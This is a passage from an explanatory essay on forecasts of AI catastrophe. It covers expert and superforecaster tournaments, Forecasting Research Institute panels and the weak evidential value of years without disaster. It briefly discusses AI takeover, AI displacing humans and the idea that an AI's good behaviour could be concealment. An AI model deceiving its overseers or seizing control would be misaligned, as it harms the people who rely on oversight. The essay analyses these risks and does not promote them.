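The medians come from separate questions, so the columns need not add up to 100%. Over a thousand years, the two groups' estimates were only ten points apart. The concerned group placed nearly all of the danger in this century, while the sceptics placed most of it later. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental tasks by 2100. The sceptics doubted that the consequences would follow quickly, partly because new technology takes time to spread. They gave a median chance of about 20% that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, compared with 4% for the concerned group. Kapoor and colleagues make a similar point about delay, though they do not infer that the risk is small.

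The disagreement also depended on the kind of harm. The concerned group's median forecast for AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100 was 12%, compared with the sceptics' 0.02%. For human misuse of AI causing a large drop in well-being, the sceptics' median was higher, at 4% compared with 2%.

This study does not directly test the two framings against each other. It defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with world output below $1 trillion a year or fewer than a million people alive. Comfortable disempowerment in a growing economy would not qualify. The closest it came to comparing the framings was a question about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, but some participants did not consider this outcome bad. The study had only 22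 participants, chosen by the organisers because they disagreed, so the results also cannot show what experts in general believe. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) is a later, peer-reviewed account of the work.

### Forecasts since then

An earlier and larger tournament in 2022 had ended in the same stalemate. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts and superforecasters had four months and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group materially changed the other's views. Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in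 the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

The sceptics' expectation of slow progress has therefore done badly so far. This weakens any argument for low risk that depends on slow progress, but it doesn't show that the concerned group's risk estimates were right. Across all 38 resolved questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology, the two groups were about equally accurate. Accuracy did not correlate significantly with beliefs about existential risk.

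The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys experts, superforecasters and the public repeatedly over three years. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050. The definition required a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Lifland and colleagues forecast different milestones, but the definitions are unlikely to explain a gap of more than twenty years between the forecasts.

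The experts may have underestimated the pace of AI progress again. In the same survey, they expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR had already measured a model at 3.1 hours.

The next round, in May and June, was about harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a median expert forecast of a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. The causes forecasters named most often were cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure.

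Experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the world's population dies within a five-year period. Their median estimate was 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and 5% and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Optimists and pessimists agreed that the risk is higher with rapid progress partly because policy and society have less time to adapt. The five-year window suits the sudden-catastrophe framing, because a decline that killed the same number of people over fifty years might never count.

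Experts also considered slower harms more likely if AI progressed rapidly. In that scenario, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight largest economies that are now democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. In the spring survey, 58% of experts expected AI to make Americans better at difficult decisions over the next twenty years, compared with 37% of the public. But 68% of experts expected people to become worse at forming meaningful relationships. These surveys record informed opinion about both kinds of danger, so they cannot replace the five tests.

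### Why quiet years prove little

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) point out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasts of existential risk get slow feedback and lack good proxies for distant outcomes. The years that have passed without a catastrophe also provide very little evidence. If the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1%, ten years will pass without one about 90% of the time. Suppose someone thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%. After ten years without a catastrophe, the probability they assign to the higher figure should fall only from 50% to 48%. Ruling out a constant 1% chance at the usual 95% confidence level would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, and AI would not stay the same for that long.

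In the 2022 tournament, which had a similar problem, individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that always predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Such an algorithm can be right for decades even though it can never predict a catastrophe.

Good harvests are also weak evidence that the irrigated region is resilient. Suppose a severe drought comes once every 25 years on average, and a fragile region fails only in such a drought. The region then has about a 66% chance of going a decade without being tested. Someone who began with a 50% estimate that the region was fragile should lower it to about 40% after ten good harvests, which is far too small a change to justify selling the last storage tanks.

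Quiet years can also result from people heeding a warning. Lifland and colleagues assume in their forecast that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If the forecast helped bring about a pause and no superhuman researcher arrived in 2027, it would not have been wrong.

Supporters of either framing can interpret contrary evidence as support. Someone who expects a takeover can treat an AI system's good behaviour as concealment, and someone who expects collapse can treat rising output as a sign of hidden fragility. But a result is evidence for a danger only if a different result would have counted against it. Both groups should therefore say in advance which results would lower their estimates of the risk, and by how much.

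Policymakers have to decide under uncertainty, which puts them in what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society vulnerable. The dilemma is less severe for hidden fragility, because people can deliberately test for it. A water authority can run a drill without its software, for example, whereas nobody can safely stage an AI takeover to find out whether it would succeed.
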